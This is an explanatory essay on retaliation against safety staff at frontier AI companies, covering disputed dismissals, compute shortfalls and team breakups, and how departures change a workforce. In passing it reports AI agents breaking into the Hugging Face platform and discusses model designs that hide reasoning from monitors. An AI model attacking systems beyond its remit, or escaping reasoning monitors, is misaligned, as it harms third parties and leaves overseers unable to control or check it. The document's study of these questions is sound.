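# Retaliation against AI safety staff and its effect on who remains

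## Safety staff, retaliation and the ways a workforce changes

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that develop the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They employ people to find, measure or reduce the dangers of what the rest of the company builds. Many of these safety staff have left since 2024. Some resigned in protest, others took similar jobs at a competitor, and a few lost their jobs in what they call punishment for speaking up and their employers call ordinary discipline. Most of the public argument has been about whether the companies treated those individuals fairly. A separate question is how the departures affect the staff who remain, who might be less worried about the dangers than their predecessors, equally worried but quieter, or much the same as before.

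### What safety staff do and what they see

Safety staff do many kinds of work. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI developers on their safety practices. In its company survey, OpenAI listed teams for dangerous-capability evaluations (tests of whether a model could, say, help someone break into a computer network), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and alignment (making models pursue what people intend). Anthropic also listed alignment and interpretability teams, along with a "frontier red team" and a group that researches safeguards against misuse.

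Other safety work relates more directly to the product. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's "Model Policy" research team and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, led research on how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental illness. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, until he resigned in autumn 2026 to criticise the industry's safety culture. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes Robinson as not especially worried about human extinction. Safety staff, including those who resign over safety, therefore do not always hold the beliefs that outsiders tend to associate with the job.

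Nobody outside the companies knows how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many full-time technical staff were on each safety team. Five returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". The best independent estimate comes from *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column published in Mint. For the column, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees.

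That figure could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted temporary fellows and people who look for bugs in return for a bounty, and it will also have missed staff with no public profile. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but declined to supply a better one. Anthropic added that all its key teams do safety work, which is partly an objection to treating safety staff as a separate group. The objection is fair, so any claim about how "the safety staff" has changed depends on who counts as a member.

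Outsiders depend on safety staff for information because little else reaches the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by the state's governor, notes that most of the available information about developers' practices is what the developers chose to disclose. It cites a 2024 index of 14 major developers in which the average transparency score was 47% on risks and 31% on the measures taken to reduce those risks.

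Third-party evaluators, such as METR, are independent organisations that examine a company's models or safety practices. They fill part of the gap, though largely on the companies' terms. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators need its approval to publish their findings before a model's release, and that it has the final say over its system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model. Google DeepMind says it has the final say over its own. OpenAI also said that outside safety tests of its model finished only after broad internal deployment, when many teams in the company already had the model for normal use. Between that deployment and the end of testing, employees are almost the only people who can notice that something is wrong.

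Thirteen current and former employees made this argument on their own behalf in June 2024. In their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that without effective government oversight of AI companies, staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The signers were asking for protection and had an interest in stressing their own importance. But Bommasani and colleagues, who were not asking for protection, agree with them that protections for whistleblowers (people who report suspected wrongdoing or danger) mostly cover breaches of the law, and that a company can release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law.

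### Dismissal, marginalisation and departure

Safety staff leave a company in several ways, and OpenAI had an example of each in the first half of 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left. OpenAI had reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he gave up equity to stay free to criticise it.

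A company can also marginalise an employee or a team, reducing their influence without dismissing anyone, by withholding resources, access or permission to publish. Jan Leike described an example at OpenAI, where he co-led the Superalignment team, a group working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote that before he resigned, his team was "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. After he resigned, OpenAI closed the team and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research.

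The categories overlap. Leike's departure was voluntary in the sense that he resigned, but he said a shortage of resources and a long disagreement about priorities had led him to it. Other departures involve no complaint about treatment. Vallone changed employers and now reports to Leike at Anthropic. Robert O'Callahan, an engineer who worked on AI chips at Google, resigned because he thought the technology was advancing too fast, and wrote that he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues.

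Any of these can involve retaliation, which means punishing an employee *because* that employee raised a concern. Establishing it requires knowing what the company would have done with the same person, after the same conduct, if he or she had never raised the concern, and no one can observe that. A dismissal that follows a complaint could be retaliation, a response to a real breach of policy that happened to come after the complaint, or a response to a real breach that the company would have overlooked in a less troublesome colleague. For instance, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives two accounts of OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026. The company says they mishandled information, and the researchers say that reason was a pretext.

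To narrow the question, it helps to know whether colleagues who did the same thing kept their jobs, whether the company's explanation stayed the same over time, and whether the manager who made the decision knew about the complaint. Nearly all of this evidence is in personnel files and private messages, which companies have legitimate reasons not to release, such as the employee's privacy. Marginalisation is even harder to establish. A safety team may get less computing power than it asked for because someone holds a grudge against it, or because the company gave many teams less than they asked for.

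Even well-documented cases can leave doubt about whether retaliation occurred. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, picked 30 whistleblowers at random from lists of notable cases across 15 industries and spent between 90 and 180 minutes researching each one. They put the share who suffered retaliation at 57–67%, a range that reflects about three cases in which they could not tell. The public record will usually be much thinner for a researcher who leaves an AI company under a confidentiality agreement than for these famous whistleblowers. The high overall rate also cannot settle any single dispute, since people whom nobody punished are less likely to become famous.

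When a cautious researcher leaves, the company has one fewer whatever the reason, so the true cause matters less to who remains than one might expect. But the remaining staff's beliefs about the cause matter a great deal, because staff will use them to decide what to say next. They may mistake an ordinary departure for retaliation, or the reverse.

### Three ways an average can move

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman introduced the standard terms for what people do when their organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit), or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes them slower to leave, which gives their efforts to change the organisation more time to work.

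Voice and exit also depend on each other. Rob Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies listen to objections partly because they fear that disillusioned staff will be harder to keep and to replace. If he is right, objections from staff are effective partly because those staff could leave.

Exit and voice describe what individuals do. To follow the effect on a whole staff it helps to do some bookkeeping. Choose a disposition that one could in principle measure in each person, such as concern about catastrophic risk on a scale from 0 to 10, and let C be its average across the staff. Compare two dates. Everyone employed on the first date either stays until the second or leaves, and everyone employed on the second date is either a stayer or a recruit. Write C₀ and C₁ for the average of everyone employed on the first and second dates, and S₀ and S₁ for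 the average of the stayers alone on those same dates. Then:

C₁ − C₀ = (S₀ − C₀) + (C₁ − S₁) + (S₁ − S₀)

S₀ and S₁ cancel on the right-hand side, leaving C₁ − C₀. The equation therefore holds for any staff and any two dates, as long as some people stayed from the first to the second.

The first bracket is *exit selection*, the change that occurs because leavers differ from stayers. The second is *entry selection*, the change due to recruits differing from the people already there. The third is *within-person change*, which occurs when stayers come to think differently.

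The terms can cancel out and leave the average unchanged, as an invented example shows. A safety staff of 100 has an average concern of 6.0. Twenty people with an average of 8.0 leave, and the 80 who stay have an average of 5.5 at the start. Over the following year, a serious incident alarms them and raises their average to 5.7. The company also hires 40 people with an average of 6.6, which brings the average of all 120 back to 6.0.

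| Term | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exit selection | S₀ − C₀ | 5.5 − 6.0 = −0.5 |
| Entry selection | C₁ − S₁ | 6.0 − 5.7 = +0.3 |
| Within-person change | S₁ − S₀ | 5.7 − 5.5 = +0.2 |
| Total | C₁ − C₀ | 6.0 − 6.0 = 0 |

A fifth of the staff has left, disproportionately the most worried members, but the average level of worry has not changed. An observer who knew only about the resignations would have expected the average to fall, and comparing only the averages from before and after would have suggested that nothing had happened.

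Exit selection also equals the share of the original staff who left, multiplied by the stayers' average minus the leavers' average, which in the example is 0.2 × (5.5 − 8.0) = −0.5. Entry selection is the recruits' share of the new staff, multiplied by the recruits' average minus the stayers' average. A few departures from a large staff therefore cannot shift its average far, however unusual the leavers were. If all 373 people in the Glass.ai count resigned on the same day, and they had been five points more concerned than everyone else at the four companies, average concern across the 11,000 employees would fall by about 0.17 points. If departures of safety staff change a company through its averages, the change is most likely to show up within the safety teams, where each leaver is a much larger share of the total.

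The equation divides a change into parts but does not explain them. A single dismissal could affect all three parts by removing one person, putting off applicants and altering what the remaining staff believe. The equation also applies to only one employer at a time, so Vallone's move was an exit at OpenAI and an entry at Anthropic, but left the industry's total unchanged. Finally, it counts people and not their influence. If a team loses its computing power but none of its members, C stays the same, so marginalisation can strip the most concerned people of influence without changing the average.

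### What people believe and what they say

C measures a disposition, which may not match a person's behaviour, such as whether they speak up. Of the thirteen people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, eight were former employees, and six of those gave their names. Of the five current employees, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind did. All four current OpenAI signers stayed anonymous, though they shared their former colleagues' view, at least on the matters in the letter. This sample is too small and self-selected to show how common this is.

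Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, sees the same pattern in interviews about existential risk that the research group Palisade released in autumn 2026. He writes that such interviews tend to feature former staff because companies discourage current staff from talking, mainly through cultural pressure. He may be right, but people who quit over the risks are also the most likely to accept an invitation to discuss them, so former employees would be overrepresented even without any pressure.

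There is better evidence that fear affects the decision to speak. Beri and Baker found that fear of retaliation was a deterrent in over 40% of their cases. Their sample includes only people who eventually spoke, not those whom fear stopped altogether, so it cannot be used to measure the size of a chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they have seen someone else punished for speaking.

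The two kinds of change look alike to an outsider. The number of employees who object to a decision is the number who are worried multiplied by the share of them willing to say so. Six people might object because 60 are worried and one in ten will say so, or because 12 are worried and half will say so. The first company already has plenty of cautious people and would hear from more of them if they felt safe, whereas the second would have to hire more.

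Four views of what has happened at AI companies follow from these distinctions. The first is that pressure leaves a workforce that is less concerned on average, because the people who mind most leave first, as Hirschman argued of organisations in decline. The second is that pressure mainly silences staff, who believe roughly what they did before but say less of it. The third is that the departures are ordinary turnover in a fast-growing industry, and hiring makes up for them. The fourth is that people who leave take their influence to competitors, evaluators, governments and the press, where they may achieve more than they could have inside.

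## Dismissals that staff call retaliation and companies call misconduct

Most of the evidence that AI companies punish their safety staff comes from a handful of disputed dismissals. In each, the employee had objected to something the company was doing, and the company says it dismissed them for a different reason. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026 has the most public detail, although most of it comes from the researchers themselves.

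### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter of 8 October to the company's safety oversight bodies, describes their work there. Korbak had co-written OpenAI's safety strategy and investigated why its newest models had become harder to monitor. Balesni, a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition that made the term popular.

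The dispute grew out of a technical question. Since late 2024, OpenAI has sold reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. People can read these steps, called the model's "chain of thought", for signs that it is about to misbehave. A 2025 paper led by Korbak and Balesni, with Wang among the co-authors, argued that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's reasoning this way. Leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also put their names to it.

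By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing AI model designs that would reason for longer while writing down less. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

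Korbak was also OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which gave him a separate reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. METR is the outside evaluator that examined how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, an incident Balesni also helped investigate. OpenAI says that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property, while Korbak says he complained internally that METR would get too little access. METR then brought in Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the logs, so he was both an outside campaigner on model design and a participant in an inquiry that OpenAI had agreed to. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's own messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

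On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but said he was worried about a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Within weeks OpenAI started a leak investigation. Its security team called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators believed Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read what the three had written to him on Signal. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically.

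A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. All three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The reasons the researchers say OpenAI gave them differ, according to their statements to the Journal and posts quoted by KJZZ and The Indian Express (2026).

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
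|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He communicated with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the sole reason |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared intellectual property | It had not approved Signal, but Signal was not the sole reason |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it | It had no problem with the access itself |

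In their letter, Korbak and colleagues argued that they had no motive to leak, because they wanted rival companies to agree on limits for designs that are hard to monitor and believed the article undermined that effort. This argument is reasonable but does not clear them, since the article also drew public attention to the kind of design they opposed. They also mentioned rumours at OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, and said that nobody had raised it with them. The letter ended by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and make clear how employees may work with outside organisations.

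The fired researchers went further in their own posts. Korbak wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni blamed the firings on their habit of "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express printed in full. They said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the letter about monitoring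 and said OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Forlini (2026) adds in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations.

OpenAI has not said which policies the researchers broke, what the information was, who received it, or whether the inquiry found the source of the leak. The company says it generally keeps individual employment matters private. That may justify not telling the public, but it is a much weaker reason not to tell the researchers. All three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them directly with any specific concerns. A lawyer might still advise the company to put nothing in writing that could turn up in a lawsuit, whether or not the dismissals were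 justified.

Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. By mid-November, none of the three dismissed staff appeared to have sued, and no regulator appeared to have published findings about their dismissal.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over attacks by the company's agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. In Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified. The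 case could make internal safety documents public, but a court could decide it without considering why three employees lost their jobs.

A lawsuit by a former employee would address that question much more directly, because each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Devin Kim filed one against xAI in June 2026. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, so a suit is most useful as evidence once the employer has to answer under the court's rules.

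### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case in 2024 resembles the October dismissals. He belonged to the Superalignment team, and OpenAI dismissed him along with Pavel Izmailov. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked. It also mentions a possible political motive, since Aschenbrenner was reportedly an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman the previous autumn.

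Aschenbrenner gave his version in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel that June. He had written an internal memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with members of the board. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that human resources then gave him a formal warning, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was a reason for his dismissal. The company also accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information, which he denied. He described it as a set of ideas about safety that he had checked for anything sensitive and then sent to three outside researchers for feedback, which he said was normal practice at OpenAI at the time. Balesni made much the same defence two years later.

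Aschenbrenner's account is unusual because he says OpenAI told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him another warning. If that is true, his complaint decided the outcome, which outsiders can almost never establish. But the claim rests on his memory of a private conversation, and OpenAI disputes it. A spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

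Early in 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, after she opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

Companies do not always cite confidentiality rules when they dismiss a critic. In her case, the accusation concerned her conduct towards a colleague. To judge the accusation, an outsider would need the colleague's complaint, any witness statements and the investigation's findings, which employers have particularly strong reasons to protect. The company could also have sincerely believed a false accusation, in which case she would have suffered an injustice but not retaliation.

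### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

The Google dispute of 2020 and 2021 predates the current wave of AI products and concerned somewhat different dangers. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied harms such as discrimination by AI systems. They and outside academics wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their environmental impact and the biases they learn from training data. In November 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names.

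Gebru and Google disagree even about whether she resigned or was fired. Gebru replied that she would take her name off the paper if Google met certain conditions, such as telling her who had reviewed it, and that otherwise she would work out a leaving date. Google answered that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and it criticised an email in which she had complained to colleagues about the company's record on diversity. Gebru says Google fired her. She had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose to end her employment on a date she had not proposed.

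Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, defended the decision on the paper in a message to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted it a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored too much relevant research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. His account suggests that Google applied a stricter standard to Gebru than to a colleague, which can be evidence of a pretext. But it is one researcher's experience, and a paper that criticised a technology central to Google's business might have received closer review whoever had written it.

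Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports, she had used automated scripts to search her work messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Someone who believes an employer is retaliating has good reason to collect documents before losing access, and collecting them can be a real breach of policy that the employer can punish. Mitchell's dismissal could therefore have resulted from Gebru's even if Google would have dismissed anyone who copied the same files.

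Google put Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, in charge of a wider responsible AI group, and she said in May 2021 that the company would double its AI ethics research staff to about 200. Samy Bengio, the manager who had supported Gebru and Mitchell, resigned in April 2021. Gebru founded the independent Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021, and Alex Hanna and Dylan Baker of Google's Ethical AI team joined her there early in 2022. Mitchell went to Hugging Face.

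Google planned to employ more people on AI ethics after the dispute than before it, but it lost both leaders of the original team, the manager who had backed them and at least two of the team's members. The planned growth could therefore have amounted to replacing the team with a different one. Nobody measured what the old and new staff believed, so there is no way to tell whether the newcomers were less critical than the people who had left.

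### Why confidentiality keeps coming up

Companies cited the handling of information against six of the eight people whose employers' reasons appear above: Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Mitchell and the three OpenAI researchers. The exceptions are Gebru and Beiermeister. The pattern may be a tactic, since almost any employee who talks to outsiders will at some point have said something that an employer could call sensitive.

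But safety work would produce the same pattern without any bad faith. An engineer who makes a model run faster rarely needs to discuss the work with people outside the company. Korbak's role as METR's technical contact required such discussions, as did Balesni's negotiation of limits across several companies. People whose jobs involve more contact with outsiders have more chances to break a confidentiality rule and are easier to accuse of it falsely. The frequency of these accusations is therefore weak evidence of how many are sincere.

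The October case was further complicated because the information OpenAI most wanted to protect was also the subject of the safety concern. A model's design can be very valuable to competitors, and it also determines how much of the model's reasoning people can read. Someone who wants companies to rule out certain designs has to describe them at least in outline. Removing the secrets from a proposal, as Balesni says he did, is a sensible precaution, but it works only if the employee and employer agree on what counts as a secret.

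Companies in these cases put their reasons in writing more often than the October dispute might suggest. Google gave Gebru its reasons by email. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI was quite explicit about its reasons for dismissing him, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out on his site, thezvi, that this made OpenAI look worse. A company that has had that experience may well disclose less next time, even when it has done nothing wrong.

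### Telling a pretext from a real breach

Courts and employment lawyers look for pretext by examining the timing of a dismissal, the treatment of comparable colleagues, the written rules and the consistency of the employer's reasons. Each of these helps only to the extent that one explanation makes the evidence more likely than the other does. If R stands for retaliation, M for a dismissal based on real misconduct, and E for a new piece of evidence, then:

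P(R | E) / P(M | E) = [P(R) / P(M)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | M)]

The left-hand side is the odds of retaliation after seeing the evidence. The first bracket on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is the strength of the evidence. If the second bracket equals 1, the evidence doesn't change the odds.

A dismissal soon after a complaint is weaker evidence of retaliation when the employee complains often. Suppose an employee complains about once a year, at random. The chance that a complaint falls in the month before an unrelated dismissal is about 8%. If half of all retaliatory dismissals come within a month of a complaint, then a complaint in that month raises the odds of retaliation relative to misconduct about sixfold (0.5 / 0.08). Now suppose the employee raises a concern every week as part of the job. Every dismissal will come soon after a complaint, and the ratio falls to about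 1. These numbers are invented, but safety researchers are much closer to the weekly case.

Korbak says he had been raising concerns for months, and Balesni had circulated his proposal over the summer, so the short gap between their objections and their dismissal reveals very little. The timing of the dismissals, about a month after The Information's article and a week after the phone checks, is more informative. This sequence fits easily with OpenAI's account, because a company would normally act on what an inquiry found. It also fits a company that was already tired of three critics and used a leak as an opportunity to dismiss them.

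The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. According to later reporting by Hindustan Times, OpenAI said in October that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. So the relationship did not simply end, although a partnership can continue in name while the outsiders learn less from it.

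thezvi quotes public posts in which all three dismissed employees had expressed alarm before they lost their jobs. Korbak had written that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10%. OpenAI knew about these views, or could easily have known, and tolerated them at least for a while. Hundreds of other employees had signed the petition to slow AI development, so agreeing with Wang on that issue cannot have been enough to get someone dismissed. This is evidence against the simplest retaliation claim, that OpenAI removes anyone who worries aloud. It is weaker evidence against the claim that OpenAI singled out three unusually effective people.

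Separating those possibilities would require knowing what happened to employees who handled information the same way but had criticised nothing. Korbak says that disappearing messages on Signal are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If he is right, other OpenAI staff probably use them for work too, and it matters whether any of them lost their jobs. OpenAI's security team questioned others during the leak inquiry, but the company has not said whom it questioned or what it found on their phones.

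The comparison would also have to cover who was investigated in the first place. Careful searches of three outspoken people's devices may turn up breaches that equally careful searches would have found on anyone's. But an investigator looking for a leak about hard-to-monitor designs would have had an obvious and innocent reason to start with the people who discussed those designs with outsiders.

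OpenAI says that its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues say that internal policies for the Hugging Face inquiry "were being developed in real time", and that they followed those policies as they then stood. Both statements could be true, because a company may have a clear general rule on sensitive information but no settled rule on how it applies to an outside investigator. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, which doesn't necessarily mean it had forbidden it. Balesni's permission to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal may not have covered every channel or topic.

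In October, Anthropic announced a more specific rule. METR staff would have "employee-like access", and Anthropic employees should share information with them, except in certain categories such as model architectures. A rule like this would have made the OpenAI dispute easier to judge. If Korbak had broken it by sending METR a description of a model's architecture, OpenAI could have named the rule and the breach without disclosing the design. The researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules of this kind in their letter. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations, so whether it publishes such rules is a fair test of its sincerity, although new rules would not show what the old ones required in September.

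Because the messages were deleted, the researchers can no longer use them to show that their conversations with Greenblatt were harmless, and OpenAI cannot show that they were harmful unless it has other evidence. The company may regard the deletion itself as a breach, particularly during an investigation of a serious security incident. That would be a lesser accusation than passing on secrets, and OpenAI has not said which it is making.

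OpenAI's stated reasons have been broadly consistent. Since the first report on 1 October, it has said that the three mishandled sensitive information. It later also referred to a pattern of violations and a wider breach of trust, which add to that explanation without contradicting it. An employer that had invented a reason might change it under questioning, so this consistency is evidence in OpenAI's favour. The evidence is only modest, because a description this broad would be easy to maintain whatever had happened.

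The specific reasons for the dismissals are harder to reconcile. Korbak says OpenAI told him that his communication with METR was the problem, but Forlini found that the company's comments did not link the dismissals to METR. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI objected to the channel he used or what he said, rather than to the contact itself, or if Korbak's account of a tense meeting is incomplete.

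Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain from public information. The only reason she reports for it is her access to an executive's email, and OpenAI says the access itself was not a problem. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with what she read, though she denies sharing any of it, or to something unrelated to the email that was part of the wider breach of trust. OpenAI could tell her the reason privately.

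## Pressure on safety staff short of dismissal

A company can reduce objections from its safety staff without dismissing anyone. It can refuse them computing power, split up their team, hold back their papers, make it expensive to leave or to criticise the company, or restrict what they may see and whom they may talk to. Companies also do all of these things for ordinary business reasons. Since the people affected often resign, there is usually no dismissal to investigate.

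### The computing power promised to Superalignment

Safety experiments on large models need the same scarce chips as a company's products. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people who knew the team's work, the team never received anything close to that. It got a much smaller share of the ordinary computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. The sources said OpenAI's leaders also routinely turned down the team's requests for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

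One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. OpenAI closed the team after about ten months. At 5% a year, the team should by then have received about 4% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Under the last schedule, 1–2% would have been enough. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%. OpenAI fell far short of what most people took the promise to mean, but a lawyer could argue that it had not yet broken it. The refused flex requests are better evidence of neglect, because they show that the team could not get chips it had a use for.

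A shortage of chips affects safety researchers who train large models more than those who write about policy, who can work without them. Researchers who train large models also often have a competitor offering to supply the chips, so the people with the most ambitious experiments are likely to leave first. Leike went to Anthropic. His team did publish research at OpenAI, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back the team's bigger ideas.

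Some of the evidence suggests that office politics made the shortage worse. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power got worse from then on, but another said the problem had existed from the start. Even if the five are right, the change may not have been a punishment. Sources also said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to get the team more chips, and any team that loses its most powerful advocate will probably do worse in the next budget.

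OpenAI's leaders also had a different idea of what safety research should be. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean more work on models in development and less on theories about future ones. If that was their view, giving Superalignment fewer chips was a decision about research priorities, but they should then have withdrawn the public promise.

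OpenAI's records of flex requests could settle much of this. If the company refused most requests from every research team, the cause was a general shortage. If refusals rose only for Superalignment after November 2023, that would suggest retaliation or the loss of Sutskever's influence. Knowing how other teams fared when they lost a senior leader for reasons unrelated to the board would help distinguish the two.

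### Splitting up teams

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 people left on the Superalignment team that it was reassigning them. It later disbanded two more teams concerned with the long-term effects of its work.

Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024, after more than six years there. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. He wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that the economic researchers, until recently part of his team, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist. The others would join various teams, and some of their projects would go to the Mission Alignment team that Joshua Achiam was building. Brundage helped to arrange the transfer and did not criticise it. He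 did not give the company's reason for splitting the team, but a group built around one senior adviser may have made little sense without him.

Mission Alignment did not last long either. In February 2026 Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and said the members would do similar work elsewhere, but did not say where. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team as a "support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. If that description is accurate, closing the team removed less safety research than its name suggests. But the team had also taken on projects from AGI Readiness 16 months before it closed, and OpenAI has not said what happened to them. Achiam had left by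 August 2026.

A third case is in dispute. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes, and had moved senior members to existing teams. Dent (2026) also covered the reported change in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson told ETV Bharat, in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both accounts have specialists working on separate risks, but they differ on whether those specialists still form one team.

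Merging safety staff into other teams can make them more effective. A researcher who sits with the engineers building a model may hear about a problem while it is still easy to fix, whereas a separate team may learn of it just before launch. But the researcher may lose some independence, particularly if the new manager's success depends on launching on time.

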